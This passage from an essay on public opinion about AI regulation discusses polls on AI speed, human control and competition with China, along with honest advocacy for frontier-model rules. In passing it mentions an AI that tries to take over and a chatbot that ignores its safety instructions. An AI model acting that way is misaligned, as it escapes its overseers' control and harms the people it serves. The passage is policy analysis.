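| India | 3 points | 53% |
| China | 1 point | 51% |

In China, the difference could be due to chance. Elsewhere, the results suggest that many people would put safety first if they had to choose, but respondents weren't told what they would give up by doing so. They could pick the safety rule and assume that companies would keep innovating without the government's help. The survey also introduced AI with the examples of job losses, facial recognition and attack drones, so respondents had these in mind rather than a catastrophe caused by a future model.

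One climate finding does seem to carry over to AI regulation. In this survey, as in the 20-country climate survey, people's circumstances explained little of their support, while what they expected to happen to them mattered more. Support for regulation did not differ by occupation, even though AI threatens some jobs far more than others.

Respondents in China and the US, the two countries that lead in AI, were less keen on international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. This could be a problem for a pause, which is much less likely to work if other countries don't join. Wide participation was one of the few things that made people accept a higher price for a climate agreement. The minister might get the same effect by announcing that China had agreed to the same tests, but the conjoint experiment didn't vary how many countries took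 part.

Two American polls from the autumn of 2026 asked about competing goals. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64 percent of adults considered development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

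People rated these goals one at a time, so they could call all of them extremely important. That may be why human control did as well as protecting workers, although messages about extinction came far behind messages about jobs when people had to pick the most compelling. The phrase "human control" is also easier to accept, because people can favour it without believing that AI could cause extinction. It covers a customer service system that won't let anyone speak to a person as well as a machine that tries to take over.

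In the CBS News poll, most Americans wanted to slow AI development, though very few wanted to stop it, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. These goals conflict unless China also slows down or the American lead is big enough to give some of it up. When voters had to choose in an earlier Change Research poll, they preferred rules to keeping the lead. Answers therefore seem to depend on whether the question presents the two goals as conflicting, and a campaign against regulation will certainly present them that way.

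The two autumn polls, like the earlier ones, did not include a cost to households from slower AI development, so they show only that the public is willing to see AI companies, and perhaps the nation, give something up.

### What voters heard in 2026

American voters heard several of these arguments from politicians and companies before the midterm elections of November 2026. Data centres were a prominent issue in major races, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Donald Trump opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Leaders of the companies that build the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

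These arguments differ in who gains and who loses. A dispute over a data centre concerns a particular place, and the centre could be built in another state. It doesn't settle how companies should test the systems they run there. Trump's argument concerns the nation. In the model, it raises c for a listener who wants her country to stay ahead, and it may also lower p, because American rules achieve less if China ignores them. Company leaders who call for a slowdown have an unusual advantage because they would seem to be arguing against their own commercial interest, but a sceptical voter may suspect that they want rules that keep smaller rivals out.

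Two voters who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC survey responded very differently. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the argument about China, saying that a rival's behaviour is no reason for Americans to be less humane. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about jobs, including his own, and could picture driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on people, but said there was nothing he could do to control what happened. His worry about his own job closely fits the self-interest account of public opinion. His remark about control suggests that evidence that a rule could work would persuade him more than a more frightening message would.

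The election results can't show which argument was most persuasive. Candidates choose messages to suit their districts, and voters who care about AI also care about prices, immigration and the president. Few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so the issue may not have affected many of their votes. A supporter of regulation who won after talking about children might have won by the same margin if she had talked about extinction instead.

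### From everyday harms to rules on catastrophe

Some advocates expect concern about present harms to grow into support for rules on catastrophic risk. A parent angry about a chatbot may conclude that companies can't supervise themselves, and then see why someone should inspect their most powerful models too. The CBS News poll offers some support for this. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and worry about jobs was especially common among those who wanted the government to restrict AI.

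This worry doesn't seem mainly selfish. More workers thought AI would make their own job easier than harder, even though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. The correlation doesn't show that one concern leads to another, since people who distrust technology companies may expect the worst about everything.

The climate research suggests that persuading people to support one policy may not win their support for others that address the same risk. The video that explained a carbon tax raised support for closely related taxes but not for compulsory insulation, which would also cut emissions. If persuasion is that specific, a story about a chatbot will increase support for rules on chatbots but do little for rules on training. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read such a story, then measuring whether support rises only for child-safety rules or also for audits of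 frontier models and a pause.

A successful rule could even reduce demand for others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people considered the planned European rules adequate. Parents who see a new child-safety law pass might feel that the government has dealt with AI, or they might learn that regulation is possible and ask for more. The German survey was conducted only once, so it can't show which reaction is more likely.

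MacAskill gives an example of how an appeal to self-interest can backfire. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering might tell people to eat less meat for their health. They may then replace beef with chicken, and since a cow provides far more meat than a chicken, more animals suffer. The listeners followed the advice, but to improve their health rather than to reduce suffering. Similarly, people who worry about jobs may demand retraining, and people who dislike a data centre may demand that it go elsewhere. Both demands are reasonable, but companies could meet them without changing how they train models.

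The risk is smaller when one law covers both kinds of harm. A government could require companies to pass tests for effects on children, security and dangerous abilities before they release a model. Parents who supported the law because of chatbots would then also help enact the tests for catastrophic risks. This approach suits audits and reporting much better than a pause. However, every extra test gives another industry or interest group a reason to oppose the bill.

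An honest speaker doesn't have to list every reason for a policy in every speech. If audits would catch chatbots that harm children, the minister can say so even if she is more afraid of extinction. But she would mislead people if she defended a pause in frontier training as a way to protect children from the chatbots they already use, because a pause would barely affect those chatbots.

The harder case is an advocate who never mentions her main reason. MacAskill says he gets nervous about any plan that doesn't promote what its advocates fundamentally believe or a weaker version of it. His concern is partly practical, because people recruited with one argument may leave when circumstances change. Supporters who discover the real motive later may also feel used, and opponents will be eager to expose it.

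Some advocates answer that present and future harms are the same problem, because in both cases developers can't reliably make AI systems do what they intend. They therefore say that talking about chatbots isn't a way of hiding their concern about future harms. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that ignores its safety instructions, but much less so for lost jobs, which usually result from AI doing what its owner wants.

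Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists could earn trust by committing, in private as well as in public, to ask governments only for measures that are worth their cost to present people, counting whatever those people are willing to pay for moral reasons. Voters can't check what advocates say in private, but they can check whether a bill would bring the benefits advertised in its leaflet. A minister who expects them to check has good reason to advertise only the benefits her tests would bring.
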